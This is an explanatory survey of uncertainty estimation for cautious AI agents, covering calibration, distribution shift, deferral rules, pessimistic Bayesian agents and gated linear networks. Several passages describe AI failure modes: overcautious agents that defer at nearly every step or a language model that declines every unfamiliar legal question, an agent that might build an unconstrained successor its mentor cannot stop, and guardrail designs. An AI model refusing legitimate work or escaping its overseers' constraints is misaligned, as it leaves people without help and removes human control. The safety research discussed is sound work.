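# Neural Network Uncertainty Estimates for Cautious Decision-Making Agents

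## Uncertainty, calibration and distribution shift

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning is the attempt to attach to each prediction a number, or some other object, that indicates how far the prediction may be off. Here the predictions come from neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that a training procedure fits to example data. Much of the interest in uncertainty estimation comes from automated decision-making. A cautious agent is a program that avoids choices whose outcomes it cannot predict, or hands them to someone else, so it needs to estimate how uncertain its predictions are. It needs this estimate most in situations unlike its training data, where a good estimate is also hardest to get.

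In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Investigators wrote that the software's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). Radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, so for about five seconds it switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". When it labeled her a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would continue along the neighboring lane, and when it labeled her an unknown object, it predicted that she would stay where she was. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the human operator's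 failure to watch the road while looking at a phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

The car had a definite prediction at every moment in those five seconds. The successive labels contradicted one another, which was evidence that none of them fitted, but a single label cannot show this, even with a high score.

### Chance and ignorance

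Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. It would remain even if the true probabilities were known (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, *probly*, 2026). If pedestrians waiting at a certain curb step out half the time, and nothing observable distinguishes those who will, even the best possible model will predict 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A network whose training data included no one pushing a bicycle across a dark road might also predict 50% for such a person, but more data or a better model could change that estimate substantially.

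One probability cannot separate the two, but several models can. Suppose ten networks, all trained on the same data, predict whether a pedestrian will step out. If every network gives 50%, the average is 50%. If five give 10% and five give 90%, the average is again 50%, but now the networks disagree. The most common way to express the difference uses entropy, $H$, a measure of unpredictability that equals one bit for even odds and zero for certainty. With $p_m$ for the prediction of network $m$ and $\bar p$ for the average prediction,

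$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where $M$ is the number of networks and $I$, the mutual information, is whatever remains. Ten networks at 50% give 1 = 1 + 0 bits. The split between 10% and 90% gives 1 = 0.47 + 0.53.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modeling convention, because the same variability can fall into either term depending on the model class and the inputs. For example, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional input feature can make some of the supposedly irreducible randomness predictable. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that with finite data, the two terms are only estimates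 of how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited data and how much would vanish, and that these estimates can be very inaccurate.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) shows that many competing uncertainty measures follow from a single decomposition once the modeler has chosen a loss function (the rule that scores errors). Besides the aleatoric and epistemic terms, this decomposition has a third term, the distance between the average prediction and the truth, which nobody can compute from the model alone. If ten networks agree on the same wrong answer, the formula above gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero.

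Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a world with two regions and a hidden fair coin. In region 0, where all the training data lie, labels are random flips independent of the hidden coin. In region 1, the label equals the hidden coin. Uncertainty about the label in region 1 is one bit, all of it epistemic by the formula. A million more samples from region 0 leave it at one bit, while a single sample from region 1 removes it. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes from the kind that only data from elsewhere removes. The second kind probably matters more for cautious agents. For example, a hospital can record ten more years of standard care and learn nothing about a drug combination that none of its doctors prescribe.

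### Calibration

Nothing a model computes internally guarantees that its uncertainty estimates are accurate, so they must be checked against actual outcomes. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities or intervals and observed frequencies. When a calibrated classifier assigns 80% confidence to its chosen class, that class is correct 80% of the time.

The usual summary for class probabilities is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

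$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. For example, 100 predictions might fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with confidence 0.9, and 48 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.80 and its gap is 0.10. The second has 40 predictions with confidence 0.6, and 26 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.65 and its gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

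The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned, as Gillis and Trappenberg warn. If all 100 predictions go into one bin, average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE halves to 0.04 because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses 15 equally spaced bins, so its ECE figures are not strictly comparable with those from papers that bin differently.

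In regression, where the outcome is a number, a network often returns a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the network is calibrated, about 68% of outcomes fall within $\mu \pm \sigma$ and about 95% within $\mu \pm 2\sigma$. The fraction of outcomes that actually falls inside a stated interval is its coverage. Suppose a network predicts braking distances with $\sigma$ = 2 meters, but only 40% of real distances, rather than 68%, fall within 2 meters of the prediction. If the errors are Gaussian and centered on the prediction, the correct $\sigma$ is about 3.8 meters, nearly twice the stated value.

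A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a model assigns every patient a 10% risk. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whom to examine. Another model assigns 1% to 900 patients, of whom 9 fall ill, and 91% to the other 100, of whom 91 fall ill. It is also perfectly calibrated. The two models differ in their Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome (lower is better), which is 0.09 for the first and about 0.017 for the second.

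### Ranking and scale

The two sepsis models have the right scale, meaning their stated risks match the observed frequencies. They differ in ranking, which is how well higher stated uncertainty goes with larger errors, or higher stated risk with more frequent harm. The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For an agent's failures, it is the probability that a randomly picked failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly picked success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Halving every risk estimate does not change the AUROC, but it makes a calibrated model understate risk by half.

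A method that does better on one of these two properties can do worse on the other. *VOLTA* (2026) compares methods for distinguishing the photographs a classifier was trained on from photographs of other kinds of object. Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction while randomly switching off parts of the network, reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the paper's own method, but its calibration was considerably worse, with an ECE above 0.04. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis therapy, notes that a clinical model can likewise separate high-risk from low-risk patients reasonably well and still give misleading estimates of the size of the risk.

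Bad scale is usually easier to repair than bad ranking. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu et al., 2026) estimates whether a robot arm will complete its task, and it handles ranking and scale separately. It first computes a pseudocount, an estimate of how often situations like the current one occurred in successful demonstrations. The resulting score ranks situations by familiarity but is not a probability. A simple calibration curve, fitted to attempts with known outcomes, then converts the score into a probability of success.

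No such curve can fix a score that ranks badly. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements and assigns a probability to each movement. The robot succeeded in 58 of 100 simulated task set-ups, and the model's action probabilities ranked failures against successes with an AUROC of 0.4485, no better than chance. A calibrator fitted to a score almost unrelated to failure will return roughly the overall failure rate every time, like the constant sepsis model. Further training on recorded successes and failures raised the AUROC to 0.73, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%, and Godwin did not test calibration.

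What an agent needs from its uncertainty estimates depends on its decision rule. If it always hands over the most uncertain 5% of cases, the estimates only need to rank cases correctly, but if it weighs the chance of harm against the downside of asking, their numerical values must also be accurate.

### When the data change

These measurements hold for the data they were made on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or calibrated on and the data it receives in use, which are then called off-distribution. The shift can be in the distribution of inputs $X$, written $P(X)$, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes $Y$, written $P(Y \mid X)$, or in both.

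Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ alone. For example, new hospital scanners produce different images of the same diseases. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) measured how alerts from one widely used sepsis model changed when the COVID-19 pandemic abruptly altered the mix of hospital patients. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts grew by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had canceled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. It is also unclear whether only the inputs changed, since a new disease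 can alter what a given set of vital signs implies.

A change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is harder to notice because the inputs may look ordinary. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a model that learns to associate a doctor's order for a lactate test with sepsis. If the hospital starts ordering the test more routinely, the same order implies a lower risk. A method that only flags unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to detect this change, since each patient's record resembles many in the training data.

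Agents also cause distribution shift by acting. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a fixed dataset, without trying actions in the world. A sepsis policy learned from hospital records may recommend a dose that the doctors in those records would not have given. Four hours later, the patient may be in a state that the records don't cover, and the policy has to base its next recommendation on that state. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) addresses this with a "guardian" mechanism that keeps the policy within the range of the clinical data. This kind of shift is hard to test for in advance because the off-distribution situations depend on the policy being tested.

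Calibration done before a distribution shift may not hold after it. Temperature scaling, the correction that needs the least computation, divides a classifier's raw outputs by one constant chosen on held-out data. Gillis and Trappenberg note that it improves calibration on data like the training data, but that the corrected model can still assign high confidence to wrong predictions after a shift.

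### Detecting the unfamiliar

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that two common methods for detecting off-distribution inputs, and so for deciding when to distrust a model, do not measure unfamiliarity. Both methods reuse the classifier. One flags an input when the class probabilities are spread out, and the other when the network's internal features lie far from those of the training data. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may label an airplane "dog" with high confidence if the airplane has the features that separate dogs from cats. An ambiguous photograph of a familiar animal can also give high uncertainty without any distribution shift. When the researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, feature distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance,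 because training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't show whether the classifier is calibrated on them. If the classifier gives 95% confidence on each of 100 unfamiliar inputs and is right on 60, its ECE on those inputs is 0.35, even though the detector correctly flagged all 100. The flag doesn't show whether the error rate is 40% or 4%, and under covariate shift it could easily be 4%. An agent that stops at every flag may therefore do very little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a language model that declines every unfamiliar legal question, which avoids false confidence but doesn't help the people asking.

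Ignoring a flag can be worse. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, but drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles.

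Detection results also call for some caution. Hofman and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, an ordinary single network was highly competitive at choosing which familiar images to abstain on, but several other methods clearly beat it at spotting images very unlike the training set. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), a detection score depends on both the kind of shift in the test and the quality of the uncertainty measure, so a method's rank on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

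### Five sources of an estimate

Five families of methods offer a cautious agent something to work with, and they return different kinds of object.

- Gated linear networks, in which the input selects the weights that each unit applies, can supply a count: an estimate of how much training data resembled the present case.
- Deep ensembles are sets of networks trained separately from different random starting points, and they return a spread, the disagreement among the members' predictions.
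- Bayesian last layers treat only the final layer's weights as unknown and return a posterior variance, which is the uncertainty that remains about the output once the data have narrowed down those weights.
- Epistemic neural networks take an additional random input, the epistemic index, and return indexed samples, predictions that vary with the index where the network is ignorant.
- Conformal methods wrap around any existing predictor and return a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

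Only the conformal set has a coverage guarantee that holds even if the underlying model is wrong. The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and distribution shift generally breaks this condition. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a 90% set may cover far fewer than 90% of the outcomes in a particular group of patients.

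## How an agent turns uncertainty into caution

An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value ignores how sure it is of that value. A cautious agent replaces the expected value with a lower number, or hands the decision to someone else. The rules for doing this differ in the kind of uncertainty they need and in how much harm a wrong estimate does.

### Penalties

The simplest rule uses the lower confidence bound. For an action $a$ with estimated mean value $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, the agent picks the action with the highest

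$$\mu(a) - k\,\sigma(a)$$

where the weight $k$ sets how cautious it is. Suppose action A has mean 10 and standard deviation 6, while B has mean 7 and standard deviation 1. With $k = 0$ the agent picks A. With $k = 2$ the scores are −2 and 5, so it picks B. Any weight above 0.6 gives the same choice.

If the network reports both standard deviations five times too small, as 1.2 and 0.2, the scores at $k = 2$ become 7.6 and 6.6, and the agent picks A. The network still ranks A as the more uncertain action, but the penalty is now too small to outweigh the gap between the means. Raising $k$ to 10 restores the original scores. A designer could find the factor of five by comparing reported deviations with actual errors on held-out data.

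This repair works only if the error factor is constant across situations. Suppose the network understates the standard deviation by a factor of 5 for B, a familiar action, and by a factor of 20 for A, an unfamiliar one. Its estimates are then 0.2 for B and 0.3 for A. At a weight of 10, B scores 5 and A scores 7, so the agent again chooses A. A weight above 30 would make it choose B, but would also penalize every familiar action by more than six true standard deviations. The error is probably uneven in most cases, and held-out data tend to resemble the training data, so they reveal only the factor for familiar situations.

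For decisions that unfold over many steps, the agent can subtract the penalty from the reward at each step and then plan as usual:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ is an uncertainty score, and $\lambda$ converts that score into units of reward. Several offline reinforcement learning methods work this way. The penalties add up along a plan, so 100 steps with a standard deviation of 1 each receive a total penalty of $100\lambda$. If the errors are independent noise, the standard deviation of the total is only 10, and the penalty is far too harsh. The penalty is about right if the errors all come from one mistaken belief, because they then have the same sign and the standard deviation of the total is 100.

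### Penalizing chance and penalizing ignorance

An agent can choose between two bets. Bet C is a fair coin toss that pays 0 or 20, and the agent has watched it thousands of times. Bet D pays the same amount every time, but the agent has never seen it played, and half of the agent's models predict 0 while the other half predict 20. For a single round, both bets have mean 10 and standard deviation 10, so a rule that penalizes total uncertainty scores them the same. Over 100 rounds, however, C pays 1,000, give or take 100, while D pays either 0 or 2,000.

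Suppose options C and D have the same expected reward and the same total uncertainty, which comes from random outcomes for C and from a lack of data for D. An agent that penalizes only epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce, picks C. An agent that penalizes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty equally is as reluctant to choose C as D, and more data won't make it less reluctant about C. In a noisy environment, it may keep avoiding decisions that it understands well.

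Ignoring aleatoric uncertainty is risky too. A treatment with a well-documented one-in-six chance of killing the patient has almost no epistemic uncertainty, so a purely epistemic penalty barely lowers its score. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that an agent facing irreducible uncertainty should still defer risky decisions to a supervisor, who may then choose to take the risk. A designer can also weight the two kinds of uncertainty separately, $\mu - k_e\sigma_e - k_a\sigma_a$, but then the agent needs a separate estimate of each.

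### Worst cases and tails

Another option is to keep a set $\mathcal M$ of models that could each be true and choose the policy that does best in the worst of them:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu \in \mathcal M} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

$V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is correct. The rule judges each policy by its lowest $V$ across the set of models. It responds only to epistemic uncertainty, because each $V$ already averages over chance. Bet C has a value of 10 under every model, so its worst case is 10, while the worst case for D is 0. The rule offers little protection if every model in the set misses the same risk. Adding models can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the size of the set controls how cautious the agent is.

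Two other rules, both common in finance, look at the bad end of the distribution of outcomes. Value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is a low quantile, the value that the outcome $R$ falls below with probability at most $\alpha$. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst $\alpha$ share of cases:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = \sup\{v : P(R < v) \le \alpha\}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_p \, dp$$

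Finance texts usually state VaR and CVaR for losses, with the sign reversed. If outcomes are Gaussian, both are lower confidence bounds. At the 5% level, VaR is $\mu - 1.64\sigma$ and CVaR is $\mu - 2.06\sigma$, so both rank B above A in the earlier example.

VaR and CVaR can disagree sharply when disasters are rare. Suppose an action pays 10 with probability 97% and −100 with probability 3%. Its mean payoff is 6.7. Its 5% VaR is 10, because the disaster is too rare to reach the 5% quantile, and it would still be 10 if the disaster were a thousand times worse. Its 5% CVaR is (0.03 × −100 + 0.02 × 10) / 0.05 = −56. CVaR seems the better choice for an agent that must avoid catastrophes, but it is harder to estimate. With 1,000 observations, an estimate of the 1% CVaR uses only the ten worst.

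Both measures cover only aleatoric uncertainty when applied to a single model's predictions. Averaging the predicted distributions over many models also captures epistemic uncertainty, but then bets C and D get identical scores again. VaR is also closely related to the prediction sets of conformal methods.

### Deferring below a threshold

Under a deferral rule, the agent acts only if it is confident enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail of this type, in which a separate AI system estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and allows or blocks it according to a risk tolerance set by people. If the harm would be a loss of $H$ and asking is a loss of $c$, an agent that minimizes expected loss should ask whenever the probability of harm exceeds $c/H$. With $H$ = 1,000 and $c$ = 5, it should ask above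 0.5%. If its estimates are five times too low, it will act without asking until the true probability reaches 2.5%.

Plaut and collaborators tested 15 language models on five multiple-choice datasets. In models tuned for chat, the probability of the chosen answer was poorly calibrated, so a rule such as "answer if the probability is at least 90%" doesn't keep errors below 10%. But correct answers tended to have higher probabilities, so a threshold fitted to questions with known answers can still work, at least on similar questions.

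### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case planning with deferral. Their agent is an idealization with unlimited computing power. It considers a countable set of world-models, each of which assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward given the full history and the next action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A mentor, who may be a human or a trusted policy, can act on the agent's behalf. At each time step, the agent does the following:

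1. It updates the probability of every world-model by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted the past well gain weight.
2. It keeps the most probable models, starting from the top, until their combined probability exceeds a parameter $\beta$. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, then $\beta$ = 0.9 keeps three models and $\beta$ = 0.95 keeps four.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among the models it kept. Call this value $Y$.
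4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and computes the value $X$ of letting that mentor act in that world.
5. It defers if $X$ exceeds $Y$ by more than a random positive amount $Z$, or if $Y$ is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

For example, if $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 2, $X$ is 0.8 and $Y$ is 0.5, the agent defers with probability 15%.

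Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. These results assume that the true environment is among the world-models, that the mentor's true policy is among the mentor-models, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum.

One safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause $E$. If the mentor never causes $E$ either, then $E$ probably never happens. The designers don't need to define $E$ or even think of it, but they do need a set of world-models that includes some able to detect it.

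The proof uses a model that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which reward is zero forever. Until then, it predicts everything exactly as well as the true model, so no evidence can count against it. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps this model in its set. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better action or defers.

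The probability that this protection lasts for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of the twin. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control would help, because the true model, and its twin with it, would gain weight before the agent started to act.

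An agent this pessimistic may be useless because it might defer at every step. With $\beta$ so close to 1, it keeps a vast number of models, and for almost any action, one of them may predict disaster. The theorem shows that the probability of deferring goes to zero over time for any $\beta$ below 1, but it gives no rate, so the decline could take longer than any practical deployment.

Cohen and Hutter also reply informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should still exploit any pattern that is more than 99% likely to be real. They suspect that humans very often miss such patterns, so the agent could outperform a human mentor. They prove that it does so in a toy case where the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. In the long run, the agent picks the better action more than half the time. The informal reply seems reasonable for $\beta$ =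 0.99 but is much weaker for $\beta$ = 0.99999999, and the safety bound may well require a value like that.

### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) simplify the design and prove a rate. True rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. The agent maximizes expected reward averaged over all its models, without taking a minimum. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and might lose a great deal.

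A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its predicted value is at most $1 - (L+1)p$. With $L = 999$, a mentor therefore takes over by the time $p$ reaches 0.2%. Mentors also take over at random for short stretches, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, so that the agent can learn from their strategies without exploring on its own.

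Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the reward of a reference policy, here the best mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove regret of order $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ over $T$ steps, for any $\epsilon$ above zero. This is sublinear, so average regret per step goes to zero as $T$ grows. The agent falls noticeably short of the best mentor on at most about $T^{2/3}$ steps, which would be 10,000 of the first million if constants are ignored.

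The safety result is also stronger than the one from 2020. The agent's own policy will never be the first to trigger an event $E$ if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes $E$ and $C$ is a fixed constant. This holds with certainty, and it doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is.

However, a larger $L$ covers more events but weakens the performance guarantee, because the performance bound grows with $L^2$. To cover an event whose shortest program is 20 bits long, $L$ must be at least about a million, even if $C$ is zero. The bound is then uninformative until $T$ exceeds roughly $10^{36}$ steps. The agent could do much better than its bound, but nobody has shown that it does.

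Ebtekar and Cohen list several other limitations. The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it would also avoid achievements beyond its mentors. It might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The agent is also not computable.

### The missing posterior

Both agents rely on a posterior over an enormous class of world-models, and no one can compute it. A practical version would need a network that approximates this posterior with a reasonable amount of computation, including in situations unlike its training data. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that existing deep networks already approximate the required kind of inference. One attempt to build a version of the 2020 agent used gated linear networks instead.

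Cohen's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, develops a pessimistic imitation learner as well as the pessimistic agent. If an event is unlikely when the demonstrator acts, the theory bounds its probability when the imitator acts. Both the agent and the imitator need better uncertainty estimates, so Cohen turns to Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts a mean and a variance at every input, using a function called a kernel to specify how much the outcome at one input reveals about the outcome at another. A cautious agent needs the variance to grow away from the data, as it does with typical kernels.

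Standard Gaussian processes are hard to use on large datasets because the time they need grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. Cohen's tree kernel reduces this to log-linear time, so ten times the data takes slightly more than ten times as long, and it reduces memory from quadratic to linear. It also clearly outperformed inducing-point methods, a common class of fast approximations, on regression benchmarks. But those benchmarks involve predicting a number from a table of inputs, which is much easier than modeling a world from camera images, so the tree kernel is at most a partial solution.

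### Asking for help without a posterior

Other recent theory uses distance instead of Bayesian inference. It starts from the problem that no algorithm can guarantee a good result when an untried action could lead to permanent paradise or permanent disaster and the agent can find out which only by trying it.

Access to a mentor helps an agent avoid catastrophe but is not sufficient. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor's advice in one situation carries over to similar ones. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn by standard methods, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the time horizon grows, while the share of steps on which it asks for help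 goes to zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. A default learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then finds the most similar earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If the distance to that state exceeds a threshold, the agent asks for help again. Otherwise, it usually takes the proposed action. Both regret and the number of questions are sublinear.

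The 2025 result uses a stricter kind of regret than the Golden Handcuffs theorem. It measures regret over separate runs of the agent and mentor from the same starting point, so early disasters count in full. The Golden Handcuffs theorem compares the two from whatever situation the agent has reached. An agent that had already ruined its prospects could do well by that measure, since the mentor could do no better from there, so Ebtekar and Cohen need a separate safety theorem.

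The guarantee weakens quickly as states become more complex. For states described by $n$ numbers, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions for $n$ = 1, 530,000 for $n$ = 10 and 930,000 for $n$ = 100.

An agent without a mentor can still decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either follow an existing policy, whose reward may be arbitrarily negative, or abstain for a reward of zero. They assume that rewards change gradually with distance from a familiar reference point where the policy is known to work. An algorithm that always acts on its first step, however unfamiliar the input, can have infinite expected regret. If every input is extremely unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because there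 is no safe way to learn. Their algorithm experiments only within a trusted region around the reference point and stops acting wherever the evidence shows harm. Its regret is sublinear if inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

These algorithms need exact distances between situations, in effect a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Plaut describes how far real detectors can fall short of this. An agent learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor and compared several rules for when to do so. Asking for help when the ensemble-based detector flagged a situation did no better than asking at random. Asking when the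 agent's preferred action had a low probability did better, and so did asking with a small fixed probability at each step, which in effect calls the mentor when a level takes too long. The fixed-probability rule works only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm.

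## Gated linear networks and visit counts

The more often an agent has met a situation, the less it usually has left to learn about it. If the world has a small number of states, the agent can count its visits to each one. But situations described by camera images or patient records hardly ever repeat exactly, so almost every exact count is zero or one. A pseudocount also includes visits to similar situations, which requires a definition of similarity.

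Veness, Lattimore and colleagues developed gated linear networks from PAQ, a family of data-compression programs (*Gated Linear Networks*, 2019). A gated linear network sorts every input into regions to make a prediction, so counting visits to those regions takes almost no extra computation.

### How the network predicts and learns

Every neuron in a gated linear network predicts the target. If the target is whether a pedestrian will step out, each neuron takes in the probabilities from the layer below and outputs its own probability. The first layer takes in the input features, squashed to lie between 0 and 1. In an ordinary neural network, only the last layer predicts the target, while the earlier layers compute features. Ordinary networks are trained by backpropagation, which sends error signals backward from the output through every layer.

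A neuron mixes the incoming probabilities $p$ using a weight vector $w$:

$$\text{output} = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \operatorname{logit}(p)\bigr), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose two neurons in the layer below output 0.9 and 0.6. Their logits are 2.20 and 0.41. With weights of 0.5 each, the weighted sum is 1.30 and the output is 0.79.

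Each neuron in a gated linear network stores several weight vectors and uses one for each input. It chooses the vector using its own set of hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The designer draws these at random before training and never changes them. They divide the input space into regions, each with its own weight vector. Two hyperplanes give up to four regions, and eight give up to 256. This method is called half-space gating. An input's signature is the list of regions it falls in, one per neuron. Inputs that point in similar directions from the origin tend to have similar signatures.

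The gates supply all the nonlinearity. The logit at each layer's input cancels the $\sigma$ at the previous layer's output, so for a fixed signature the network reduces to a single linear mixer.

Learning is local. After the outcome $x$ (0 or 1) arrives, each neuron adjusts only the weight vector it just used:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\text{output} - x)\,\operatorname{logit}(p)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the pedestrian in the example does step out and $\eta$ = 0.1, the weights rise from 0.5 to about 0.547 and 0.509, and the same inputs would now give 0.80. A neuron's loss is a convex function of the weights in use, which means it has no local minima that are worse than the best one. The network therefore doesn't need careful initialization, and it can learn from a single pass through the data. In exchange, it gives up learning features.

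### What the universality result requires

Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2017) prove in *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* that a large enough gated linear network learns essentially any function that assigns a probability to each input. Their theorem shows that the network's local updates find suitable weights, whereas most universality theorems for neural networks show only that such weights exist.

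The theorem applies only if inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, or come from a process that settles into one. The learning rule must have vanishing average regret, and the set of gates must be rich enough. Random half-spaces are rich enough if the input distribution has a density. The result holds only in the limit of infinite data and, in the general case, infinitely many layers, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

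A gated linear network with a small, fixed set of gates can fail completely. Veness and colleagues give an example with two input coordinates, where the target is 1 if both have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If each neuron's gate looks at only one coordinate, every neuron converges to predicting 1/2 for every input. Weights that solve the problem exist, but the neurons in a layer would have to be adjusted jointly to find them, and each neuron minimizes only its own error.

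The theorem also doesn't cover inputs outside the support of the data, the set where training inputs can occur. Veness and colleagues exclude that case by assuming no covariate shift, but a cautious agent can't make that assumption.

### From visits to a pseudocount

Training on one example changes the network's predictions most in the region that contains the example, and less in regions that share fewer half-spaces with that region. Sezener, Hutter and colleagues (2020) used this to estimate uncertainty in *Online Learning in Contextual Bandits using Gated Linear Networks*. They keep a separate network for each action. Each neuron $u$ keeps a count $N_u$ of how many times the agent has taken that action while the input was in the neuron's currently active region. This is the number of times the weights now in use have been trained.

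The counts differ between neurons because each neuron cuts up the space differently. A plain average would let many familiar regions hide an unfamiliar one, so the method uses a soft minimum:

$$\hat N = \frac{\sum_u t^{-N_u/N_{\max}}\,N_u}{\sum_u t^{-N_u/N_{\max}}}$$

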